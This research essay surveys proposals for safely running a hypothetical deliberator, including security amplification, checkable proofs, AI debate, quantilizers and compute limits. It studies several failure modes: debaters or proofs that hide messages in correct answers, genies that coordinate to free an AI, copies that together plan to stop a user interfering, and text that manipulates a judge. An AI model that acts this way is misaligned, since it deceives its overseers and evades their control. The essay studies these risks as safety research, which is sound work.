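5. a reason to think that a group behaves cooperatively if all its members do

Christiano wrote software for the meta-execution procedure, but some abilities can't be divided into parts. Someone who knows French may need to see a whole sentence to translate it. Christiano proposed dividing the task anyway and accepting a worse translation. After enough rounds, the group might not know French at all and be able only to suggest a dictionary.

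For the measure of complexity, he imagines picking a question at random by some sensible method. Half the time, the method picks a question, imagines dividing it, and returns one of the pieces. If μ(Q) is the probability of getting question Q, then its complexity is

k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q)

so a question that comes up once in 2^60 tries has a complexity of 60 bits. He was sure that this wasn't the right definition and expected that someone could do better.

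The definition does help to show when a piece is simpler than the question it came from. "When did [a] happen?" could be a step toward deciding whether [a] helped cause the Great Depression, or whether [a] was a consequence of the Spanish flu. If each question divides into N pieces, the probability of a piece Q′ is at least

μ(Q′) ≥ (total probability of the questions that lead to Q′) / 2N

With 16 pieces, this means dividing by 32, which adds 5 bits to the limit on the piece's complexity. Suppose 1,024 questions of 60 bits each all lead to the same piece. Their total probability is 2^−50, so the piece's probability is at least 2^−55, and its complexity is at most 55 bits. But if only eight such questions lead to it, the limit is 62 bits, and the piece might be more complex than the original question. So a piece is sure to be simpler only if it reveals fairly little about which question it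 came from.

An attacker could look for arguments that are just as dangerous after the group divides them up. Christiano considers an argument that convinces a person, still seems convincing when they read a summary of how they evaluated it, and still seems convincing when they read a summary of that second evaluation. More rounds of security amplification wouldn't help against such an argument. He found it hard to think of one that was plainly wrong, and he wasn't sure an argument that passed every such test should be called unreasonable.

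### Are the small questions safe?

Christiano felt fairly comfortable assuming that 10^8 (100 million) questions would contain no attack, and quite uncomfortable assuming the same of 10^30. He didn't know where in between the attacks would start. A team could test 100 million random questions on a careful person who has heard about all the known dangers. Christiano would be surprised if any were harmful, and thought the person could probably learn to resist any that were. A team that deliberately looked for attacks might find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as one that sampled at random.

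This is the most practical part of the argument, because at most 10^8 questions can each have a probability of 10^−8 or more, and people could check that many. But a tester who reads a harmful message may be convinced by it and report that it was fine. Someone else who has not read the message would need to notice from the tester's conclusions that something had gone wrong.

William Saunders, an AI safety researcher, shows how restrictive these limits are in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018). He calculates roughly what each participant could look at:

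| Kind of input | With 10^8 possibilities | With 10^30 possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a 10,000-word vocabulary | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Pixels in 16 shades of gray | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

Ordinary English allows more words because most sequences of words never occur in it.

### Can cooperative people form an uncooperative group?

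The last requirement can fail even if nobody reads anything harmful. Suppose one copy asks "What does the user want?", gets an approximate answer, and then asks "What behavior is best according to those values?" Each question seems innocent, but together they could produce a plan that works against the user, such as keeping the user from interfering because interference would make those values harder to achieve.

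In the discussion of Wei Dai's 2018 essay *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano suggested that the copy's second question should instead be what to do given that these values are its best guess about what the user wants. The copy then still has a reason to ask the user for more information, and if it notices itself planning to stop the user, it can recognize that the plan is bad. The people dividing the questions have to know that this difference matters, so it isn't enough for them to be sensible and well-meaning.

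The deliberator would make the corresponding mistake if it asked for a summary of its values and then for the U that best satisfies that summary. Anything the summary left out would disappear from U. The group could then choose a siren world without anyone having read it.

Harmful patterns can also spread through a large group. If copies keep passing on whatever wording or method gets results, they select for things that are good at being passed on. Christiano thought further amplification could probably deal with this, but that the tools for analyzing it didn't exist yet.

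### One moral question in pieces

Imagine a woman who asks the group for advice. Her father is dying and has asked about the bakery he founded. "It's doing all right, isn't it?" he said. The bakery went bankrupt in March, and she wants to know whether to tell him. The group might proceed like this:

1. One copy sees "Should [person] tell [relative] about [event]?" It asks others whether the news would upset him, whether he wants to know, and whether he could do anything about it.
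2. A copy opens [event], sees that a business he founded has failed, and replies that the news would upset him.
3. Another copy opens his question, sees "It's doing all right, isn't it?", and replies that he asked, so he wants to know.
4. A third copy sees that he has only days to live, and replies that he couldn't do anything about it.
5. The first copy now sees "Telling him causes distress, grants a request and has no practical use." It decides using a general rule about honesty.

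Each of these steps is reasonable. But someone who read the whole letter might think the father wanted comfort, not information. Or the letter might mention that he had always hated being protected, which would make the same words sound like a test of his daughter's honesty. The copy that interpreted his question saw only the question. The group could add a step asking whether he wanted reassurance, but someone would have to think of it, and the copy that received it would need much of the letter to answer.

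Now suppose the letter is a 300-word story that a search has selected because it convinces nearly every reader that honesty never matters. Dividing it works well here. The copies report that a man is dying, that a lie comforts him and that the narrator approves, and none of this is very persuasive. But a truthful story that ought to change someone's mind would be just as unpersuasive when divided. The procedure weakens both moral insight and manipulation, because both can depend on taking in a whole case at once.

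For judgments that people can make but can't explain, Christiano suggested that the group could ask about many variations of a case, look for reasons why people's reactions to it might be unreliable, and treat any one reaction as a single piece of evidence. This would help if a case small enough for one copy to read still produced the reaction, which it might not in the bakery example.

Dai's essay makes a similar point about cooperation. To help someone, you have to work out what they meant, imagine what they would object to, and balance their request against their other interests. People do much of this without knowing how they do it. If each copy sees only a fragment, the group may take requests too literally and not notice that they were ambiguous. It could try to learn good judgment from outside experts instead, but it would face the same choice about how much to show them, because pieces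 large enough for the experts to use what they know might also corrupt them.

### A person or a lookup table?

If a participant can receive only 10^8 different inputs, someone could record the participant's response to each one and replace the person with a lookup table. Saunders therefore says that anyone who doubts that a huge number of lookup tables could solve a problem should also doubt that a group of people restricted this narrowly could.

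He later described two ways to prepare such a system. A research team could write out 100 million questions, along with the smaller questions to ask for each one and a little code for combining the answers. Or the team could write a manual and train people to follow it. The trained people would act as a compressed version of a table too big to write down, just as translators can translate far more ten-word sentences than anyone could list.

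One reason to use people was that they bring common sense to problems the designers didn't foresee. With a table, the system's safety comes mostly from the team that prepared it. Dai asked whether this goes back to relying on researchers to solve every critical problem beforehand. Saunders agreed to some extent, but pointed out that a table can contain far more than a formal theory. For example, the team could add misspelled versions of every question, or a thousand extra questions that check for signs of trouble.

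The loss is more serious for an idealized deliberator, because the designers chose one so that they wouldn't have to settle moral questions themselves. They also wanted someone with centuries to think, but each copy in this system thinks for only a few minutes.

It isn't clear how capable the deliberator would be with such limits. Christiano asks whether enough copies of a person who can respond only to the billion most common questions could still become arbitrarily smart together. He has some informal evidence from a game in which two debaters disagree about what an image shows. One says it is a cat because it has pointy ears, then defends this with simpler claims about lines and angles, until the judge needs to look at only one pixel. After three rounds of the game, he thought an honest debater could win quite easily. But a moral disagreement may not break down into anything people can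 agree on as easily as the shade of a pixel.

### Why work on the idea thinned out

Christiano published his description of security amplification in 2016. He later added a note saying that the general approach still seemed plausible to him, but it was now clear that meta-execution on its own "can't work". He didn't explain why in the note.

Dai later raised the further problem that dividing a task into smaller ones is like programming, and programmers make mistakes. Suppose the group evaluates an argument by having a separate copy check each step, but forgets to check that words keep the same meaning throughout. The group could then accept this argument: people desire pleasure, so pleasure is desirable; we ought to pursue whatever is desirable; so we ought to pursue pleasure. In the first step, "desirable" means that people can desire it, while in the second it means that they should. A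 search for arguments that the group accepts would find many like this, and each could be harmless to anyone who read it whole.

Dai was answering Christiano, who had said that the weaknesses need fixing in any case because useful systems have to search over many options, and that he mostly hoped security amplification would fix them. But Christiano had also written that security amplification removes only weaknesses that came from the human, so it seems unable to fix a mistake in the rules for dividing questions.

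Other people had doubts about the larger scheme that includes security amplification. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that Christiano's answers to individual objections made other difficulties worse, and he couldn't see any concrete version in which everything worked at once. Saunders became more nervous about the scheme after realizing how little each participant would read.

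Someone later searched LessWrong for "security amplification" and "meta-execution" and found only one passing reference from the previous three years. They asked whether people had decided that the problem was unimportant or too hard, or whether there were just too few researchers. One person answered that the approach sounded like building a bureaucracy out of many well-behaved agents, and that the bureaucracy wouldn't necessarily behave well itself.

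Another researcher doubted that a system with such narrow inputs could compete with other AI systems. That would be a good reason for a company to lose interest, but it matters less for the deliberator. Nobody has to run the deliberation, so it can be as slow and wasteful as the designer likes. But the bureaucracy problem is no easier to solve, and a hypothetical bureaucracy has no users who could complain about its decisions.

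## Can results be checked instead of trusted?

For some questions, the deliberator can check the result, so it doesn't need to divide the question among many readers to limit what each one sees. If a program returns 101 and 103 as the factors of 10,403, the deliberator can multiply them to confirm the answer. The answer is right even if the program contains an agent that wants to deceive the deliberator.

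The deliberator can also check a formal proof without trusting whoever supplied it. Every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules, so a small program can check a proof of any length. The deliberator has to trust this program, which it could write itself, but it can then learn that the proof is valid without reading it.

### Choosing among correct answers

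A valid proof can still be dangerous to read. Suppose a proof contains 20 pairs of steps, and the steps in each pair can come in either order. The proof then has 2^20 valid versions, so whoever chooses the version can send the reader 20 bits. Writers of real proofs have much more freedom, because they can also choose variable names and add unnecessary steps. A long proof could contain an entire harmful message and still pass the check.

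*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives an example of a correct answer that reveals more than was asked for. A program searches a list for a marked entry by looking at random places. One half of the list has three times as many marked entries as the other, but an observer doesn't know which half. When the program returns a marked entry from the second half, the observer's confidence that this half has more should rise from 50% to 75%. A program that secretly favors one half can therefore use its choices to send a message, even though every entry it returns is correct.

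The online essay *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* imagines a brilliant genie who hates humanity and can speak only through a filter. If someone requests a proof of a famous conjecture, the genie could choose a valid proof that hides a threat. To remove that choice, the essay proposes that the filter report only whether the genie found a proof, and always after exactly ten minutes so that the timing can't carry a message.

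The owner asks one genie for a proof of length 1, another for a proof of length 2, and so on until a genie succeeds. The owner then asks whether any proof of that length begins with 0, and works out the rest one symbol at a time. If every genie does its best, the owner ends up with the shortest proof, or the first in alphabetical order if several are equally short. No genie chooses which proof this is. A more sophisticated version would need only about 80 questions to get a proof a trillion symbols long.

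The owner rewards each genie that finds a proof and destroys each one that doesn't, which is supposed to make them do their best. But commenters pointed out that genies can cooperate without communicating if each can predict what the others will do. They could all withhold harmless proofs until the questions led to a proof containing a message that would free an AI to serve them all. The author argued that a genie that cared most about its own reward wouldn't sacrifice itself by withholding a proof, but later added a note saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

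A deliberator with a hypercomputer can get a proof of the theorem without any genies. It writes a loop that goes through every string up to some maximum length, from shortest to longest and alphabetically within each length, and stops at the first one that passes the checker. The loop has no aims and doesn't choose between proofs. The first valid proof could still be harmful, but if one valid proof in 2^40 is harmful and the order has nothing to do with harm, the chance is about one in a trillion. If the deliberator only wants to know whether the theorem is true, it can avoid this risk by having the loop report only whether it found a proof.

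The deliberator itself has to choose the order of the proofs. If it lets an untrusted program suggest a notation for them, and the program can pick from 2^20 notations that each put a different proof first, the program regains its 20 bits of influence over which proof comes first.

Fixed-order selection also helps less when the deliberator is searching for a program, because the shortest program that passes a test could still be one of the "demons" such a search can find.

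### Questions without a checker

These checks require a formal statement of what counts as a correct answer. "The best argument about what is good" has no such statement. The deliberator can formalize parts of ethics, for example by asking whether any voting rule satisfies a particular list of fairness conditions. A proof would settle that question, but it wouldn't show that these are the conditions a fair voting rule should satisfy.

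The result would be checkable if the best argument were defined as the one that H, the model of the person, would rate highest, but this would bring back the problem of siren worlds. To do better, the deliberator needs a way to discover flaws in arguments that it finds convincing.

### Two opponents and a judge

The main proposal for such questions is debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced a version in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One system's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The central hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

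The first example in "AI Safety via Debate" is about where a judge should go on vacation. One debater, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of the passport, and doesn't need to hear every fact about both places. If both debaters choose their strongest arguments, a single line of argument can be evidence about all the arguments they could have made.

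Debate can work even when the full argument is astronomically long. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are really 168. Bob asks how many are below 500. If she correctly says 95, she has to claim that there are 74 in the upper half, which is one too many. Bob chooses that half, and Alice has to divide it again. After about ten rounds, she is defending the claim that a single number, such as 901, is prime. The judge finds that 901 is 17 × 53 and awards the debate to Bob. With 2^1000 numbers, this would take only about a thousand rounds.

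Irving and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Polynomial means that the memory might grow with the square or cube of the question's length, but not exponentially. For any such problem, there is a polynomial-time judge and a debate with polynomially many steps that the right side wins if both debaters play optimally. Without an opponent, the same kind of judge could check only problems in NP, where each correct "yes" has a short proof.

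The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge is an algorithm suited to the problem. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy for debates with human judges, and say that whether people are good enough judges is an empirical question. The theorem also gives the deliberator no new abilities, because a hypercomputer can solve any problem in PSPACE directly. The deliberator would want debate for questions it can't formalize, which the theorem doesn't cover.

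Even when a debate reaches the right verdict, a debater can still choose among correct answers. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe and also wants the judge to blame poor maintenance. The debater can win by choosing true evidence that points to maintenance failures.

In one formal model, a debater hides a message by slightly shifting each probability in a long series it reports. Small enough shifts hardly affect its chance of winning. The information it can convey grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds times the square of the shift, until it has conveyed the whole message. So a debater who makes the shifts ten times smaller might need 100 times as many rounds to convey the same amount. The opponent can catch smaller shifts by checking the average over many rounds, but that makes more work for the judge and addresses only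 this way of hiding a message.

### When neither side can find the mistake

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported on tests of debate with human debaters and judges. They fixed several problems along the way. For example, a dishonest debater could say something ambiguous and later claim whichever meaning was more convenient. Their remedy was to save a copy of the debater at the moment it made the statement, so that the opponent could question the copy about what it meant. (They played this with people, but the rule is designed for AI systems, which are easy to copy.)

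They couldn't fix the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither knows which step is wrong. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose prime factors are too large for anyone to find with known methods. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number.

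The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. Suppose an argument has a million steps and the judge has time to check 1,000 of them at random. If exactly one step is false, the judge has a 0.1% chance of finding it. Otherwise, the judge sees 1,000 correct steps, just as with a sound argument.

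In the RSA example, a judge might learn to distrust the argument because it looks different from an honest one. Barnes and Christiano thought obfuscated arguments about the physics questions in their tests were much harder to recognize. To make one, a debater picks a claim that would probably be true if its answer were right and would have about a 50% chance of being true if its answer were wrong. It argues that this claim supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

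Writing out every step wouldn't solve the problem. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of a computation that a human can judge may be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own version is short. Similarly, an expert may be justified in being 90% confident of something without being able to give a layperson an argument they can check step by step.

The original theorem avoids this difficulty because a debater with unlimited computing power can always find the false step. With such debaters and the rule about questioning copies, debate can handle the class NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. If the honest debater has only polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano think we can essentially trust only conclusions in a much smaller class, MA, where the judge could check a complete proof using random numbers.

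### Estimating where the mistake might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the false step. One debater, the prover, makes an argument, and the other, the estimator, gives probabilities:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the correct answer is yes.
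2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the argument into smaller claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims. If the prover said that the earlier probability was too high or too low, it gains points if the new probabilities bear this out and loses points if they point the other way.
4. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process from step 2 with the estimator's probability for that claim.
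5. In the last round, a human judges a claim small enough to assess directly. This round has the largest possible reward.

Suppose a dishonest prover divides the possible factors of a number into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one range does, but neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and states that exactly one is false. Whichever range the prover chooses, it can't show that 90% was unreasonable, so it gains almost nothing by hiding the mistake.

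The main theorem has two parts. The first, soundness, says that for any prover there is an estimator, using a limited multiple of the prover's computation, that keeps the prover's average score to at most

(chance that the prover's answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where d is the number of levels in the argument and η is an error that more computation can reduce. The second, completeness, says that an honest prover can nearly always expect a score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. Together they make answering correctly the prover's best policy, apart from small errors.

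Completeness has two conditions. The prover must know the right answer to every smaller claim in its argument, and the argument must be stable. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε. An argument that a drug works because two thirds of the studies support it has a ρ of 4, since a few bad studies wouldn't change the majority. An argument that needs all ten of its claims to be true has a ρ of 10, because ten 1% risks can add up to a 10% risk.

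The size of ρ makes a large difference over several levels. With five levels, an honest prover's guaranteed score is 1/4,096 if ρ is 4, but 1/1,000,000 if ρ is 10. Honesty is worthwhile only if the error η is smaller than that score, and the estimator's computation grows with 1/η². So the second case needs about 60,000 times as much computation, if the arguments are otherwise alike. The method doesn't save much work compared with checking the entire argument unless ρ is much smaller than the number of claims at each level.

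Soundness doesn't require stability, so a delicate argument loses even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail. It would still be a serious loss for the deliberator, because a new moral insight might depend on a long chain of reasoning where every step matters. The exact definition of stability also matters. The definition in an earlier version of the paper caused an error in the main theorem, which three of the coauthors found and corrected.

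### Experiments with people and AI judges

In the first experiment on debate, Irving and colleagues used a neural network as the judge, which had to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels of the image. With random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. But neither program could lie about a pixel's value, which made lies unusually easy to expose.

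*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debates in ordinary language. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement from a pair, in three turns of at most 100 words. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate, and the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. In a comparison condition called consultancy, the judge could question a single AI that argued for one statement. The five experiments had 507 human participants in total.

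| Judges | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% | Yes |
| People, consultancy | 51% | 49% | No |
| People, debate followed by a related question | 51% | 58% | No |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 46% | 65% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% | No |

Debate helped people more than consultancy did, but 58% isn't much better than guessing between two statements. Some of the improvement could come from confusion, since people who were right 41% of the time would improve to 50% if the debate made them guess at random. The weighted vote is more encouraging. But when panels of similar judges discussed the debate, those in a correct minority gave up their answers more often than those in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. Carro and colleagues take this as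 a sign that wrong positions may sometimes be more persuasive.

Debate may also be useful mainly as protection against a single bad adviser. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges assessed claims about Covid and climate change. Their accuracy dropped sharply when a single adviser argued confidently for the wrong side, but held up better when they read a debate.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps a weaker AI judge a stronger AI's work. The stronger AI wrote solutions to 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and the weaker AI judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised a combined score for recognizing right and wrong solutions by 7 to 16 points, compared with letting the stronger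 AI defend its solution alone. The critic made no measurable difference in the other two pairings.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. Rounds of argument after the first criticism did not measurably help. Judges could check these claims because they could see the problem and the solution, but a judge of a moral argument may have nothing comparable to check.

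These experiments measure accuracy on questions with known answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions, which are closer to what the deliberator would ask, but it therefore could not measure how often the judges were right. None of the debaters searched all possible arguments for one that would mislead a particular judge.

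### Debaters with unlimited search

The deliberator could define two debaters that do this, using H to predict its response to every possible debate. Obfuscated arguments would then stop being a problem, because the honest debater could factor any number and find the false step in any argument. The deliberator wouldn't need prover-estimator debate, which is designed for debaters with limited computing power.

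However, both debaters would also know every weakness in H. With perfect play, the rules and starting position determine the result of a fixed-length debate, as in chess, and H is part of the rules. If some message makes H vote for whoever sent it, regardless of any reply, the first debater to send it wins on every question. Honesty may still win if the opponent can always break the message's influence by explaining the trick. So debate would work only if the most effective lie in the entire search space has a reply that works on H.

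Irving and colleagues considered the danger that an AI could take over a judge's mind through text. They thought a single short sentence was unlikely to be enough, so an opponent would have time to point out the attempt. Keeping statements short gives less protection against unlimited search. If each statement has only 10^8 possible versions, a debate of ten statements still has 10^80 possible versions, and the debaters can plan the whole sequence in advance.

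The theorems don't help with this, because they define correctness by human judgment. In prover-estimator debate, the person sees only a small claim in the last round, without the rest of the argument. This leaves less room for manipulation, much as dividing questions into pieces does, but if the person misjudges the claim, that judgment is still correct by the theorem's definition.

More judges might help if they have different weaknesses. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote, and a weighted vote improved people's accuracy in Carro's experiment. But copies of H all have the same weaknesses, so the deliberator would need trustworthy models of different people to act as judges.

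It could at least test whether debate works on H. It could run debates about thousands of mathematical questions whose answers it can verify, have copies of H judge them without seeing the proofs, and read only how often the true side won. It could also repeat each debate with the speaking order reversed, as Irving and colleagues suggest. If whoever speaks first always wins, the debaters have probably found a message that works regardless of the truth. If the true side always wins, that is good evidence that debate works for mathematics but weaker evidence that it works for ethics, where an honest debater may have no simple fact like 17 × 53 = 901 to end on.

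The deliberator could also limit how much the debaters can search. Weaker debaters would find fewer ways to manipulate H, but they would also miss more of the false steps in each other's arguments. Some level of computing power might let them find nearly all of the mistakes that matter and none of the messages that would overwhelm H, but nobody has shown that such a level exists.

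## How much computing power should the deliberator have, and who decides?

Weaker debaters would find fewer ways to manipulate H, as would weaker versions of any other program the deliberator might run. But the deliberator also needs computing power, and with only a word processor it might never finish its work. The definition would still need a value for U. If the designer supplied a default number, the outer AI's actions could not change it, so the outer AI would have no reason to do anything useful.

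Whether there is a safe middle level of computing power depends on how common useful messages are compared with harmful ones. Suppose a program draws messages at random and shows the deliberator the most convincing one. As in the earlier example, one message in 2^40 is harmful, and harmful messages are always more convincing than the rest. One in 2^30 contains an insight the deliberator needs, and these messages are more convincing than all others except the harmful ones.

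| Messages searched | Chance that a useful one is among them | Chance that a harmful one is among them |
|---|---|---|
| 2^25 | 3% | 0.003% |
| 2^30 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 2^33 | 99.97% | 0.8% |
| 2^36 | practically 100% | 6% |
| 2^40 | practically 100% | 63% |

With these numbers, a search of around 2^33 messages would be a good choice. But if only one message in 2^45 were useful, no search size would work, because a search large enough to find a useful message would also include about 32 harmful ones. Easier moral questions may be like the first case and harder ones like the second.

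*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a related result about AI agents that pursue a fixed goal and judge their actions only by the outcome. Under the paper's conditions, random behavior is safe because it isn't competent enough to do much damage. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network would fall over, whereas a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. The designer could prevent this by describing the right goal precisely enough, but that would take an impractical amount of information. Limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount also prevents the catastrophe, and still produces valuable outcomes. A program that searches for convincing essays is similar, because its goal is also fixed and only roughly right. To use the result, though, a designer would have to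 find out how much to limit the program for a particular person.

### Stopping programs after a million years

In 2012 people discussed a limit on running time, to stop accidental loops from hanging the terminal. Christiano had warned that a complete safeguard of this kind would run into problems of self-reference. One reader didn't see why, since you can close a Python program that gets stuck in a loop and start again.

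Christiano answered that people close a program because it has taken more than a few seconds, not because they know it is in a loop. The definition could also set a time limit, such as a million years. But any fixed limit would rule out some programs he ultimately wanted to allow.

As a partial solution, each program could save its work before reaching the limit, so that the deliberator could restart it from that point. An accidental loop would then waste only a million years of hypothetical time. But a calculation of 10^1000 steps would need more restarts than any person could approve.

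The reader who suggested a halting oracle wanted to keep the limit but count each call to the oracle as one step.

Neither version does much to prevent harmful searches. A program running at a billion steps per second takes about 3 × 10^22 steps in a million years. If rating one message takes a billion steps, it can rate around 2^45 messages, of which about 30 would be harmful. The oracle makes the problem much worse. Once the deliberator knows the highest rating that any gigabyte file gets, it can work out a file with that rating one bit at a time, much as the genies' owner worked out a proof. A gigabyte is eight billion bits, so it would find the most convincing file after about eight billion calls, which would take about eight seconds at a billion calls per second.

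A much tighter limit would help, but running time is only a rough measure of how hard a program searches. A program with an accurate enough model of H might find a harmful message without rating many candidates, by calculating which changes to a message would have the most effect, as programs do to create adversarial images.

### Limiting how strongly a program selects

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers limit selection directly. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, explains how they differ from an AI that always takes the highest-rated action. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human would be likely to take, ranks them, and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

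Picking from the top tenth makes each action in that tenth ten times as likely as before, and rules out the others. In general, if D(a) is the ordinary probability of action a, the quantilizer chooses it with probability at most

D(a) / q

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the ordinary harm, even if all the harmful actions are in the top fraction.

For the deliberator, the ordinary distribution might be the essays that a thoughtful person would write. A program could draw 2^30 of them, keep the 1,024 most convincing, and show the deliberator one at random, so q is 2^−20. If one ordinary essay in 2^40 is harmful, the risk that the deliberator sees a harmful one is at most 2^−40 × 2^20 = 2^−20, or about one in a million. The same limit applies if the deliberator reads the best of 2^20 randomly drawn essays.

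A critic of quantilizers similarly argued that a quantilizer is roughly equivalent to a perfect optimizer that can output only log₂(1/q) bits, which is 20 bits here. If you number a long list of random strategies, about one in 2^20 will be in the top fraction, so it takes about 20 bits to name one. He considered quantilizers a failure because he thought people at MIRI had already looked at restricting an AI's outputs and had been dissatisfied.

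The deliberator can use this equivalence to get longer answers. A 20-bit answer normally has room for only a word or two, but if it is the number of an essay in a random list of a million, the deliberator gets a whole essay to read, and the limit on the risk still applies.

But the list must already contain sensible essays. Choosing the best of a million strings of random letters would give about as much control as choosing four letters. If the list contained books from simulated planets, whose authors may be writing for the deliberator, harmful books might be common even before the program selected any. MIRI accepts that quantilizers depend strongly on the choice of distribution.

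Establishing that only one essay in 2^40 is harmful would also be hard. Suppose copies of the deliberator read 100 million ordinary essays, and independent observers are certain that none did any harm. By the usual statistical standard, this shows only that fewer than about 3 in 100 million are harmful. With q at 2^−20, the risk could still be 3%. Supporting a figure of one in 2^40 would take more than three trillion harmless essays. *MONA* (2025), a paper on preventing AI systems from exploiting flaws in their goals, lists a related weakness of quantilizers, the difficulty of assessing what counts as "good enough".

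### When the guarantee holds

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when a quantilizer has the best guarantee. He divides the true value of an action into U, the part a program can measure, and I, the part it can't. (His U is unrelated to the deliberator's number.) Suppose I is never positive, and ordinary behavior loses at most k on average through I. Then the quantilizer's expected true value is at least

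(expected value of U) − k/q

and no other strategy has a better guarantee.

This fails if the unmeasured part can be very good as well as very bad. If half of all ordinary essays have an unmeasured benefit of 100 and the other half have an unmeasured harm of 100, the average is zero, so reading them at random seems fine. But if the harmful half is also more convincing, a quantilizer that chooses from the most convincing half will choose only harmful essays. Carey shows that imitating ordinary behavior is then the only strategy with any guarantee. The limit on the chance of reading a harmful message still holds, because good messages can't offset that probability, but it doesn't limit how many good messages the deliberator will miss.

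Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks with misleading scores. In one, a simulated hopping robot was supposed to move forward, but its score measured how far it leaned. A program that maximized the score leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers, which learned from recordings of people playing, on average achieved more of the real goal than the maximizers in all three tasks.

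The quantilizers did less well against programs that only imitated the recordings. A quantilizer using the top 1% was substantially better than imitation at the hopping task, but quantilizers were somewhat worse at driving a car up a hill and playing pinball. Pinball was the only one of the three tasks where the theory gave a guarantee. These quantilizers were also learned approximations, and 1% is 10,000 times larger than one in a million.

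Opinions differ on how useful quantilizers are in practice. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), which finds that catastrophic outcomes are possible even in toy models with strong safety guarantees, mentions them as one possible way forward. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that their benefits probably won't justify restricting all of an AI's planning and actions. The deliberator has no competitors, so it can be slow. But if fewer than one essay in a million contains the insight it needs, it may never find that insight with a quantilizer.

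### Can the deliberator set its own limits?

The designer could write these limits into the definition or let the deliberator choose them. One participant in the early discussions thought designers shouldn't overengineer the deliberator's setting, because the deliberator is meant to do philosophical research that we don't understand how to do. This participant wanted them to concentrate on safeguards that encourage good research and keep dangerous AI from arising inside the setting. The defender of indirect normativity argued that the deliberators can notice any problem we can notice now, and concluded that the only critical problems are ones nobody can solve.

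There is some case for letting the deliberator decide how much computing power to use. It may have centuries to study the question, while the designer has to decide beforehand and can't correct a mistake. The deliberator can also leave excess power unused, but it can't give itself more if it has too little.

But the deliberator has to notice the danger in time. It makes its first queries before it has colleagues, safeguards or a theory of what can go wrong, and it may need more queries to develop them. The designer can help by choosing someone who already knows about siren worlds and by leaving them notes. A sensible person would begin with queries that involve no search, such as running a copy of themselves for a day and reading what it wrote. The early period could therefore be fairly safe, unless the deliberator is impatient and runs a huge search in the first hour.

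A harmful message could also change the deliberator's judgment about the limits. The deliberator would notice that it had changed its mind, but its reasons would seem good to it. It might then sincerely conclude that the limits were unnecessary and remove them. If the deliberator can remove them at any time, the limits protect it only while its judgment is sound.

Even a deliberator that handles every query carefully can fail through repetition. If each query independently has a one in a million chance of returning a harmful message, the chance of at least one in n queries is

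1 − (1 − 10^−6)^n

This is about 0.1% for 1,000 queries, 63% for a million, and 99.995% for ten million. A community that works for centuries could easily make ten million queries.

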